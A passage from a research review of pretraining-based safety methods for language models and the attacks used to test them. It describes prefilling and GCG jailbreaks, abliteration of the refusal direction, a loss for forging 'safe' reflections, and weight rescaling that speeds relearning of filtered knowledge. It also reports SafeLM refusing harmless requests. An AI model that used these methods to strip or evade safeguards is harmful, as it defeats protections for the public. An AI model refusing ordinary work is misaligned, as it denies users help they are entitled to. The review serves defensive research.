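| GCG on AdvBench | Unsafe compliance | 35.70% | 23.55% | 1.56% |

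Unsafe compliance is a better measure than refusal rate here. Small models under attack often produce irrelevant or incoherent text, which explains how the baseline could fail to refuse 90% of the DirectHarm4 requests but comply with only 21%. A reply can also open with an apology and then provide what was requested.

By this measure, SafeLM did 3 points better than the baseline under prefilling, 12 points better under GCG on AdvBench, and almost 4 points worse under GCG on DirectHarm4. The advantage is small and inconsistent, in line with what Sam and colleagues found for ordinary decoding.

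The comparison is less controlled than the one SafeLM's developers ran. SafeLM had six times as much pretraining data as the other two models and different post-training. The team's own post-training data also included examples of recovering from a harmful opening, which directly train a model to resist prefilling. SafeLM's developers list no such data, so SafeLM's pretraining may have helped more than the table suggests. A public checkpoint that combines raw pretraining data with SafeLM's style of post-training would be a fairer baseline, but the team did not attack it.

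SafeLM was also the most likely of the three to refuse harmless requests. It was helpful on 88.66% of ordinary instructions, compared with 93.67% for the baseline. It once declined to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, partly on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. This caution gave little protection once an attack had got the model past the opening of its reply.

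### Harmless and harmful fine-tuning

SafeLM's best results came after harmless fine-tuning, and an independent test supports them. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the released SafeLM and the public SmolLM2 the same safety post-training, then fine-tuned each for one pass through GSM8K, the school mathematics problems used in the original test. The average ASR on four lists of plain requests rose from 0.16% to 0.80% for SafeLM and from 2.58% to 14.16% for SmolLM2.

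These rates are far below the 23.0% and 38.8% that Maini and colleagues reported after similar fine-tuning with ordinary decoding. ASR after fine-tuning evidently depends heavily on the details of training and testing. Both teams found an effect in the same direction, though, and that agreement is more informative than either set of percentages.

SafeLM was much weaker than SmolLM2 at ordinary tasks, with an average accuracy of 27.42% against 48.00%. On two of the four tests, it did little better than guessing. The safety data probably didn't cause most of this gap, because Maini and colleagues found no such loss when they kept the rest of the training the same. A less capable model may write less convincing harmful answers, which would lower its ASR for reasons unrelated to refusal.

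Shang and colleagues then replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, and tested the models on other harmful questions. SafeLM's ASR was 23.20% when a fifth of the data was harmful and 40.80% when two fifths was. SmolLM2's ASR was 57.40% when only a tenth was harmful. SafeLM's advantage therefore also holds when some of the data is harmful.

*Beyond Safe Data* fine-tuned its models on harmful requests with harmful answers, adding only a few examples from each model's original post-training. The unsafe compliance rates of SafeLM and the baseline both rose above 75%, and SafeLM with SafeBeam still exceeded 60%. The two studies used different questions and judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that safety pretraining slows the loss of refusals but does not prevent it. An attacker who can choose the fine-tuning data can remove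 most of the protection.

Shang and colleagues also tried to pass SafeLM's protection on to SmolLM2. SmolLM2 wrote replies to prompts from SafeLM's pretraining data and was trained to bring its token probabilities closer to SafeLM's. This lowered its ASR from 14.16% to 5.16% after the mathematics fine-tuning, without hurting its accuracy. The benefit disappeared once a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

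### Filtering without the other ingredients

O'Brien and colleagues tested two of the instruction-tuned models from the SafeLM project, the baseline and one whose pretraining data was filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model lacked the rest of the SafeLM recipe, so the results show how filtering affects behavior but don't apply to SafeLM as a whole.

They tuned five attacks: few-shot prompts containing examples of compliance, a single GCG suffix meant to work on every request, optimized changes to the model's internal activations, and two forms of adversarial fine-tuning. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the baseline and substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which an attacker can send through an ordinary chat window. Perhaps few-shot prompts work so well here because they show the model the pattern of harmful compliance that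 the filter had removed. The result agrees with SafeLM's ablation, in which training on only the safest documents raised the attack success rate.

Both models held up fairly well against the GCG suffix and the changes to activations. The GCG result is weak evidence of robustness because the search ran for only five iterations, compared with 500 in Sam and colleagues' experiments. Circuit Breakers, applied after pretraining, protected both models better than filtering did, although Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on another model.

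### Removing the refusal direction

Someone who has downloaded a model can also edit its activations while it runs. Abliteration is a simple way to do this. It estimates the model's refusal direction and removes it from the activations:

h′ = h − α⟨h, v⟩v,

where h is the vector of activations at some layer, v is the refusal direction with length one, and α is the strength of the edit. With α = 1, nothing is left along v. The attack needs no gradients and no training, which makes it much cheaper than GCG or fine-tuning.

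Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, used abliteration to find out which parts of SafeLM's training matter. They applied the same procedure to SmolLM2, three other open models and six SafeLM checkpoints, and gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after.

Before the edit, the checkpoint trained on safe and rewritten documents refused more harmful prompts than any other, but the edit removed many of those refusals. The checkpoints trained on raw data or only the safest documents also lost refusals. Adding either harmfulness tags or refusal dialogues to the rewritten documents reduced the loss, and the checkpoint trained with the full recipe, which includes both, lost the fewest refusals of the six. The model that refused most in the plain test was therefore not the one that best kept its refusals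 after the edit.

Agnihotri and colleagues think that the combined data spreads the signals behind refusal more widely through the model, so removing one direction leaves others in place. Their result is the best evidence so far that pretraining can produce a different kind of refusal from ordinary post-training. But if refusal does lie along several directions, an attacker who knows this can remove several of them. The researchers did not test this attack.

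The attack may also have missed the right direction in some models. According to the paper, the team centered the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separately, each on its own average, and then took the direction of greatest remaining variation. Centering them separately removes the difference between the averages, which other researchers usually use as the refusal direction. If the team ran the procedure as written, it could have missed refusal in some models and made them look robust when they were not. Qwen3 lost no refusals, although earlier work had found its predecessor, Qwen2.5, highly susceptible.

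The study's evidence does not establish its claim that refusal training alone is the most fragile ingredient, because none of the six checkpoints was trained on refusal dialogues without rewritten documents. Its judge recorded only whether a model refused, not whether the answer was useful. With 50 harmful prompts per model, each prompt changes the refusal rate by two percentage points.

### How Safety Reflection Pretraining works

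SRP splits each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words, usually at the end of a sentence. A small classifier labels each segment either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence, and the label goes into the text right after the segment as a short reflection. An unsafe segment also ends with the end-of-document marker, so the model learns to stop there.

The post-training examples have the same format, except that each reply begins with a reflection on the user's request. The finished model produces these reflections itself as it writes. A reflection always follows the text it judges, unlike SafeLM's tags, which sit at random points in harmful passages and can come before the text they refer to. The reflection method needs no special decoder.

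This helps especially against prefilling, because the attacker writes the opening of the answer but the model still generates the assessment of it. In one example, the prefilled answer was about breaking into a car. The model continued it for less than two sentences, labeled the text as describing an illegal act, and stopped.

The comparison with SafeLM does not show how much of SRP's success comes from pretraining, so *Beyond Safe Data* trained versions with reflections in only one stage.

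| Reflections added in | Prefilling | GCG on DirectHarm4 | GCG on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.24% | 21.19% | 35.70% |
| Pretraining only | 65.45% | 22.37% | 60.15% |
| Post-training only | 17.68% | 4.89% | 7.41% |
| Both stages | 7.47% | 2.89% | 1.56% |

These are rates of unsafe compliance. Reflections in pretraining alone did not help, and on AdvBench they were associated with a much higher attack success rate (ASR). Post-training alone accounts for most of the improvement. Adding reflections to pretraining lowered the rates by a further 2 to 10 percentage points, which eliminated two fifths to four fifths of the attacks that still succeeded. Early training seems to make the behavior more reliable, provided that post-training teaches the model to use it.

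### SRP without the provider's help

Under fine-tuning attacks, SRP had an ASR of 0.00% with harmless data and 7.00% with harmful data. Both figures are for a setting where the provider keeps the weights private and controls how customers fine-tune and run the model. The provider mixes around 30 of the original post-training examples into the customer's data. It also changes the chat template so that every reply starts with the marker that opens a reflection.

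When the team removed both measures, the ASR rose to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and 79.50% after adversarial fine-tuning. The second figure is similar to those for SafeLM and the baseline, which exceeded 75% even with some of their original examples mixed in. A richer version of SRP, in which each reflection also hints at what comes next, did no better. Its ASR rose from zero to 33.50% after harmless fine-tuning without reflections in the data.

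Pretraining on reflections made the behavior last longer under adversarial fine-tuning than post-training alone did, but only in the setting where the provider kept control. The team states this limit, and the method could still be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. It offers very little tamper resistance to anyone releasing weights.

### Whether the attacks targeted the reflections

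SRP's low ASR under GCG would be more convincing if the attack had tried to defeat the reflections. The paper's account of GCG mentions no term for them. The team concludes that GCG struggles to find a suffix that suppresses reflection, but the objective it describes gives the search no reason to look for one. By analogy with the attack by Zhang and colleagues, a defense-specific objective could be

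loss = −log P(harmful reply | request + suffix) − λ Σ log P("safe" at reflection j | text so far),

where the sum covers every reflection in the reply and λ sets how much weight they get. The attacker would have to obtain a false "safe" on the request and again after each segment, so a long harmful reply would be harder to get than a short one. On the other hand, the same network writes the reply and the reflections, and the suffix influences both. The reflections also make mistakes without any attack. On a test of unsafe responses, the SRP model recognized 91.22% of them, up from 80.35% with reflections in post-training only, and missed the rest.

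The prefilling attack on the 1.7-billion-parameter models was also standard. It supplied the start of a harmful answer but no forged reflection. An attacker who can write part of the reply could just as easily forge a "safe" verdict, and the team tried this in a much smaller experiment.

### A synthetic world with safe training data

That experiment tests whether a model trained only on safe text can still learn something harmful. It uses MedSafetyWorld, an invented set of 10,000 drugs and 1,500 health outcomes, in which the researchers know every fact the model has seen. Forward statements give a drug's effect, and reverse statements name a drug that causes a given effect. The researchers treat only reverse statements about dangerous effects as harmful. Saying that a given drug causes heart failure is allowed, because patients need to know about side effects.

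The team trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text. Every model then learned to refuse the harmful questions. The judge counted an attack as successful only if the model named a correct drug, so vague or invented answers did not count.

| Pretraining data | ASR under prefilling | ASR after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.60% | 43.20% |
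| Harmful statements rewritten | 43.00% | 62.00% |
| Harmful statements removed, reflections added | 7.60% | 2.20% |

The filtered model was never trained on a harmful statement, yet prefilling elicited a correct harmful answer almost a third of the time. Its training data did state that certain drugs cause dangerous effects, and it had learned from harmless cases to identify a drug from its effect, so it could combine the two. Rewriting did worse than removal, probably because a rewritten statement still connects the effect with the drug, even if it adds a warning.

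The results explain how a model trained on carefully cleaned text could still give harmful answers under attack. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in real models, because the facts in MedSafetyWorld follow simple patterns that are easy to reverse, whereas working out a dangerous procedure from scattered facts would usually take more steps.

For prefilling, the team started the model's reply with either a neutral word or a forged "safe" verdict, and reported the higher of the two ASRs. The separate figures show how much the forged verdict changes the ASR. The team also ran a harder version of the task, in which two drugs act through intermediate changes in the body.

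| Task | Reflections added in | Neutral opening | Forged "safe" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Post-training only | 25.60% | 44.20% |
| Simple | Both stages | 3.60% | 7.60% |
| Harder | Post-training only | 2.20% | 64.20% |
| Harder | Both stages | 0.40% | 16.80% |

On the harder task, a developer who tested the model with reflections in post-training only, using just the neutral opening, would have reported an ASR of 2.20%, while an attacker who knew about the reflections and forged one would have succeeded 64.20% of the time. Pretraining with reflections cut the ASR under the forgery to 16.80%. This is the paper's strongest evidence for training on reflections early, because the attack targeted the defense itself. However, the attack was weak, with one forged verdict and no optimization, and the paper does not report the same test on the 1.7-billion-parameter models.

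The team also tried a stricter filter that removed every statement about a dangerous effect, including the permitted ones about side effects. Both ASRs fell almost to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions dropped from 73.46% to 53.89%, and the team concludes that this loss is too large. The test may exaggerate the damage, because some of the permitted questions are about dangerous side effects, which the filter had removed from the data. If the three kinds of permitted question count equally and were about equally easy before, failing every question of that kind would lower accuracy by about 24 points, more than the actual drop of about 20. The model may therefore have lost little beyond the knowledge that the filter was meant to withhold.

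## Attacks on models trained without the dangerous material

Data filtering of the kind O'Brien and colleagues studied avoids the usual weakness to jailbreaks because the model has no dangerous knowledge to extract. An attacker has to supply the missing material in the prompt, rely on the model to infer it from related facts (as the models in MedSafetyWorld did), or teach it to the model through further training. Filtering can still look more robust than it is if the fine-tuning attack used to test it is poorly designed.

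### Recovery cost as the measure

Refusal rates provide little information about a filtered model, so a better measure is how much data and compute it takes to restore the missing capability. Anyone with the weights and the removed documents could always, in principle, restore it by resuming pretraining. A filter works to the extent that it increases the data and compute needed to do so.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the recovery time for a given attack as

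τ = the smallest t for which L(θₜ) ≤ ε,

where θₜ stands for the weights after t training updates, L is the model's average error on the attacker's data, and ε is the error at which the attacker is satisfied. Other teams count training tokens instead of updates. They often set the target at the error of a comparable model trained without the filter.

The effort needed to recover a filtered capability is the effort the easiest attack takes. Nobody can try every attack, so any measurement gives only an upper bound on that effort. For example, a badly chosen learning rate makes the capability look harder to recover than it is.

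### How O'Brien and colleagues filtered and tested

The Deep Ignorance models have 6.9 billion parameters, about four times as many as SafeLM. O'Brien and colleagues trained each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion were an annealing stage with a larger share of high-quality and specialized text.

A language model built the keyword list by extracting terms from 24,453 documents on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. A document with at least two of these terms counted as suspect. Both filters removed every suspect document from the main pretraining data and differed only in the annealing stage. In that stage, the strong filter again removed all suspect documents (9.36% of the total), while the weak filter removed only those that a classifier also flagged as dangerous (4.96% of the total). Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

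The team tested knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one. It used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark whose questions are fairly harmless in themselves. It is easy to score above chance on such tests without knowing the answers. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP-Bio right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team made two stricter versions. The first drops questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, which presents each answer separately and bases the score on the probability the model assigns to it.

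The filtered models scored near chance on the cloze test. On the multiple-choice test they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, although Circuit Breakers lowered scores further. The team found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

### Attacks on the filtered models

Two of the attacks used only the prompt. One showed the model 16 solved questions before the test question, and the other added a single GCG suffix optimized to work on every question. The filtered models resisted the suffix better than Circuit Breakers did on average, but they did worse against the solved questions.

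In a third attack, O'Brien and colleagues altered the model's internal activations at five layers, optimizing the changes on 32 questions so that the model would answer correctly. The attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but failed on the cloze test. They suspect that it mostly helped the model guess among the options.

The main attack was adversarial fine-tuning. The team trained each model on the 24,453 biology documents twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Some runs updated every weight, while others used LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The filtered models resisted this attack better than any post-training safeguard in the comparison. Earlier safeguards had typically lasted a few dozen to a few hundred steps.

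The contrast with SafeLM is clearest under benign fine-tuning. After the same amount of training on Wikipedia text, the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology had not increased, while Circuit Breakers quickly stopped working. Harmless data can restore a behavior that safety training suppressed, but it can't teach facts it doesn't contain.

Each attack run took only about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous information should be harder to collect than this harmless substitute. That is plausible, but the $200,000 also paid for the test questions, and the training documents included biology papers, which an attacker could probably gather for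 much less. The team adds that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the annealing data. This gave no clear benefit, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The models may have learned enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

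### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering does little against an attacker who already has the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

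O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information with a search tool could read it without the model's help. This is a good answer for a single fact in one abstract, but a weaker one for a novice who wants a model to find, connect and explain many technical papers, the task where a capable agent would help most.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to it. In one version, the model could read medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those tokens.

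They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams.

The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model knows at release, not how much training it takes to restore the knowledge. To measure that, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For each model they used the learning rate that reached this point fastest, which makes the attack stronger than one with a fixed rate. They compared filtering with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method applied after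 pretraining that scrambles a model's internal representation of an unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens against document filtering as against RMU, and 13 times as many against token filtering with placeholders. The 13-fold increase is a real improvement over RMU, but it is much smaller than the factor of 7,000.

Filtering may also affect how well a model learns to refuse. Li and colleagues found that training on toxic text made toxicity easier to control, which suggests that a model trained without such text might be harder to train to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions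 almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that a model can easily tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, whereas recognizing toxicity requires judging familiar words in context.

### Storing knowledge where developers can delete it

Every filter misses some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) proposes Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a training method that tolerates such mistakes. SGTM reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. On text labeled as biology, it blocks updates to everything outside the reserved part. On some of the other text, it switches the reserved part off so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero, which deletes most of what they hold.

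The method tolerates missed labels because unlabeled biology text also tends to update the reserved weights more strongly. Once the network has begun to store biology in those weights, it tends to store further biology there too.

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They fine-tuned it on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 92 million biology tokens, the same as for a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It took 85 million for a filter that removed only biology articles, and 13 million for RMU. The original corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so the attack on SGTM required about two thirds of that amount.

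The removed knowledge was therefore as hard to recover with SGTM as with strict filtering, and SGTM preserved more knowledge of neighboring subjects. It also made the model slightly worse at everything else, by about as much as a 5% cut in training compute would. In the later stages of the attack, the SGTM model recovered the removed knowledge at about the same rate as a filtered model of similar general ability, so some of its apparent resistance may be due to its being a weaker model.

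### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a method that filters out dangerous documents and also trains the model against some of them. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of their corpus, then pretrained as usual except for one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents every 50 steps. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable, while gradient ascent makes it less probable.

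At about one billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to undo filtering alone and 2.09 million to undo DETER, about 20 times as many. DETER's advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to about 20 times at one billion. As in Rathi and Radford's tests, the attack used the learning rate and schedule that restored each model fastest.

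The result is less clear on medical questions. DETER kept an advantage over document filtering throughout the attack, but token filtering had caught up by the end. Glarou and Jaggi also say that the attacker recovered every model within the budget and that these budgets are small. 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the pretraining tokens, and 0.10 million is about the length of a novel.

| Study | Largest model | Tokens to undo RMU | Tokens to undo document filtering | Tokens to undo other methods |
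|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 13 million | 85 or 92 million | 92 million (SGTM) |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Reference | 1.5 times RMU | 13 times RMU (token filtering) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 0.15 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million (token filtering), 2.09 million (DETER) |

The numbers of tokens needed to undo each method, listed in the table, are not comparable across studies. Undoing document filtering took at least 85 million tokens in one study and 0.10 million in another, on a model four times as large. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of target, the model whose performance the attacker tries to match. Shilov and colleagues used a target that had trained on the same kind of Wikipedia article as the attacker used. Glarou and Jaggi's target was an unfiltered model that had learned medicine from web pages, so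 an attacker who trained on medical papers could match it on such papers partly by learning their style. The starting point for RMU was also different in Glarou and Jaggi's study, because they applied it to a model that was already filtered.

The effect of scale also depends on the measure. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones, but needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi found that the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell from 0.13 million to 0.10 million as the models grew ninefold. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through.

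### Durability claims that did not last

These results should be read cautiously because earlier claims of tamper resistance weakened under further testing. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a post-training method called TAR and described it as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its developers had tried. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues cite that work and a study by Che and colleagues as showing that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning attacks and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They left TAR out of their own comparison partly for these reasons.

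More recent safeguards have similar weaknesses. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defenses against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that an attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Simpler, well-known attacks raised the attack success rate against such defenses from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The developers had assumed that an attacker would need to add harmful knowledge to the model, which already contained it.

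The last problem applies much less to filtered models, which lack the knowledge that a simpler attack would draw out. But a filter's developers also choose which fine-tuning attack to report, and a different attack could restore that knowledge with much less fine-tuning.

### Why removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues directly challenged the idea behind Deep Ignorance. They used a mathematical argument about what a filter can guarantee and experiments with the released models.

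The mathematical part starts from mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero when they are independent. If a developer removes a set of harmful documents completely and nothing else in training depends on it, the finished weights carry zero information about that particular set. This does not mean that an attacker must start from nothing and will therefore need a long time.

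Rosati and colleagues give a tiny counterexample. The input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model computes ax with a single weight a. The developer releases it with a = 0. Its output is always zero, so it reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

L(a) = ½(a − 1)²,

which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then perfect. It had learned nothing about the task but was ideally placed to learn it. A real model that knows a lot of ordinary biology could be well placed to learn dangerous biology too, though the example does not show how often that happens.

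The order of training examples also matters. In another small model, each harmless update after a harmful example shrinks that example's effect on the weight, so the released model behaves almost as if it had not been trained on it. However, the sign of the weight still reveals the example exactly. Two models can therefore hold the same information but differ in how long it takes to recover.

### The same function at different speeds

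The more surprising point is that two models can compute exactly the same function and still fine-tune at different speeds. A quadratic with one parameter shows why. Let the model's output be w, the target be w*, and the loss be ½(w − w*)². Gradient descent with step size 0.01 changes the error as follows:

new error = (1 − 0.01) × old error.

Each step removes 1% of the error, so halving it takes 69 steps. Now store the same number as w = 5v and train v. The output is the same as before, but the slope with respect to v is five times as steep, and each change in v moves the output five times as far. The two effects multiply:

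new error = (1 − 0.01 × 25) × old error.

Each step now removes a quarter of the error, and halving it takes only three steps.

If a network had only one parameter, an attacker could get the same speed by making the steps 25 times larger. A real network has billions of parameters, and rescaling only some of them changes how fast they train relative to the rest, which a single learning rate cannot reproduce.

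Language models allow this kind of rescaling in their attention layers. These layers decide how much one token should influence another by multiplying a query vector q by a key vector k. Multiplying every query weight by α and dividing every key weight by α leaves the result unchanged:

(αq) · (k/α) = q · k.

The rescaling takes one pass through these weights and needs no data or training. Rosati and colleagues applied it to two Deep Ignorance models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates and tested the models on the remaining 100 questions.

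| Model | α | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Without rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly. With α = 8, it matched the unfiltered model on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model with α = 1/24 made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. In a similar test on a very small model from which the team had tried to erase a subject after training, rescaling cut the steps needed to relearn the subject from 280 to 25.

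Apparent tamper resistance that comes only from how the weights are scaled closely resembles gradient masking, because an attacker can remove it by rescaling the weights first.

### How far the challenge reaches

The mathematical result is convincing within its scope. Even if a developer proves that certain documents never entered the training data, the model may still learn their contents quickly. Any guarantee of slow learning has to cover the fastest-learning version of the model that an attacker can reach by rescaling.

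The experiment is weaker evidence against Deep Ignorance. Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions but only narrowed it on the held-out questions, from about 15 points to 6. That remaining gap is too uncertain to be strong evidence either way, because the experiment used 100 questions and three runs that differed only in the order of the training data.

The comparison is also lopsided. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but reported no test of the unfiltered model with α = 8. An attacker would choose the best scale for each model, and the unfiltered model might then again outperform the filtered one. Only a defender would slow a model down, and an attacker could reverse the change.

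The attack was narrow. It used plain gradient descent with one learning rate, and rescaling may affect other optimizers differently. It lasted 293 updates, compared with the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues ran, and it trained on quiz questions instead of scientific text. The questions came from the full WMDP-Bio pool, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Two of the four held-out results are no better than that, so the models may have been learning how to take the test as much as biology.

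For these reasons, the experiment cannot support the paper's opening claim that the earlier results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization". The paper's discussion section more carefully presents the finding as a limit on what information removal can certify, not on whether filtering is useful. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Settling the dispute would require rescaling both models over the same range, tuning the optimizer for each, and repeating the long fine-tuning attack with the stricter cloze test. This would take fairly little compute, since the models are public and Rosati and colleagues ran their tests on a single GPU.

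### What developers disclose

Companies have published much less about filtering the training data of their own models. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes using a classifier to remove information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. The report calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. This is reasonable, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little measurable knowledge to remove.

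Chen and colleagues added the classifier that did best on artificial test documents as a second filtering stage, but it made no improvement, and the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one with no filter. They leave this section's central question, how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning could restore, to future work.

Several other developers mentioned filtering in their 2025 publications, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models tested rigorously for dangerous capabilities after removing the safeguards.

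*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, went much further. It assumed an attacker with expert skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve the model's biology skills and remove refusals, which fell to nearly zero for unsafe requests. They also trained it to search the web, so the attack combined fine-tuning with outside information, as had the attack that defeated every Deep Ignorance model. The resulting model was still less capable overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold.

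The study includes a rough test of filtering. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an earlier model's filters for weapons-related text and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose data had not been halved this way, after training both to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on biology, and the team concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect. This is weak evidence about thorough filtering, since about half the data remained and the two models may have differed in other ways.

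Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result could also be good news, because if halving the biology data reduced the model's abilities so little, an attacker might gain little by adding more. They did not test this by continuing to pretrain gpt-oss on biology text, which is the most direct way to find out what their filter had kept the model from learning.

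## Errors from single runs, automated judges and overlapping data

A fixed prompt set can mislead even when nobody adapts an attack to the model. It contains only a small sample of possible requests, and a model trained again on the same data might respond to them differently. The automated judge also mislabels some responses, and the training data may resemble the test prompts. These errors can make a data-centric method look better or worse than it is.

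### How much 100 prompts can show

Suppose a model complies with 8 of 100 harmful requests. Its measured ASR is 8%, but another 100 requests of the same kind would probably give a different figure. Statisticians often express this uncertainty with the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured ASR, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.08 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 4% to 15%, so the true rate could be almost twice the measured one. Four times as many requests only halve the width: 32 successes in 400 give an interval of about 6% to 11%. Even zero successes in 100 leave room for a true rate of almost 4%.

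Souly and colleagues make a similar calculation for StrongREJECT. In the worst case, its 313 requests give a jailbreak's average score to within about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90% confidence. They consider this precise enough for developing an attack but not for definitively measuring a model's robustness.

These formulas assume that the requests are independent, and benchmark requests often aren't. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb. A model that refuses one will probably refuse most of the others, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. But two models tested on the same requests face the same easy and hard cases, which can make the difference between their scores more certain than it would seem from their separate intervals.

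### Two pretraining runs on the same data

A developer who credits a low ASR to the training data is making a claim about every model that the data could produce, not only the one tested. These models can differ because pretraining uses random starting weights and a random data order. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much this matters. They took one-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, an earlier project that had done three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes, which are corpora with particular choices of filtering and mixing. They then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models.

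The study sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. It then calculated, for every pair of models, how closely these rates matched across prompts, correcting for the noise from using only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over | Leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse |
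|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

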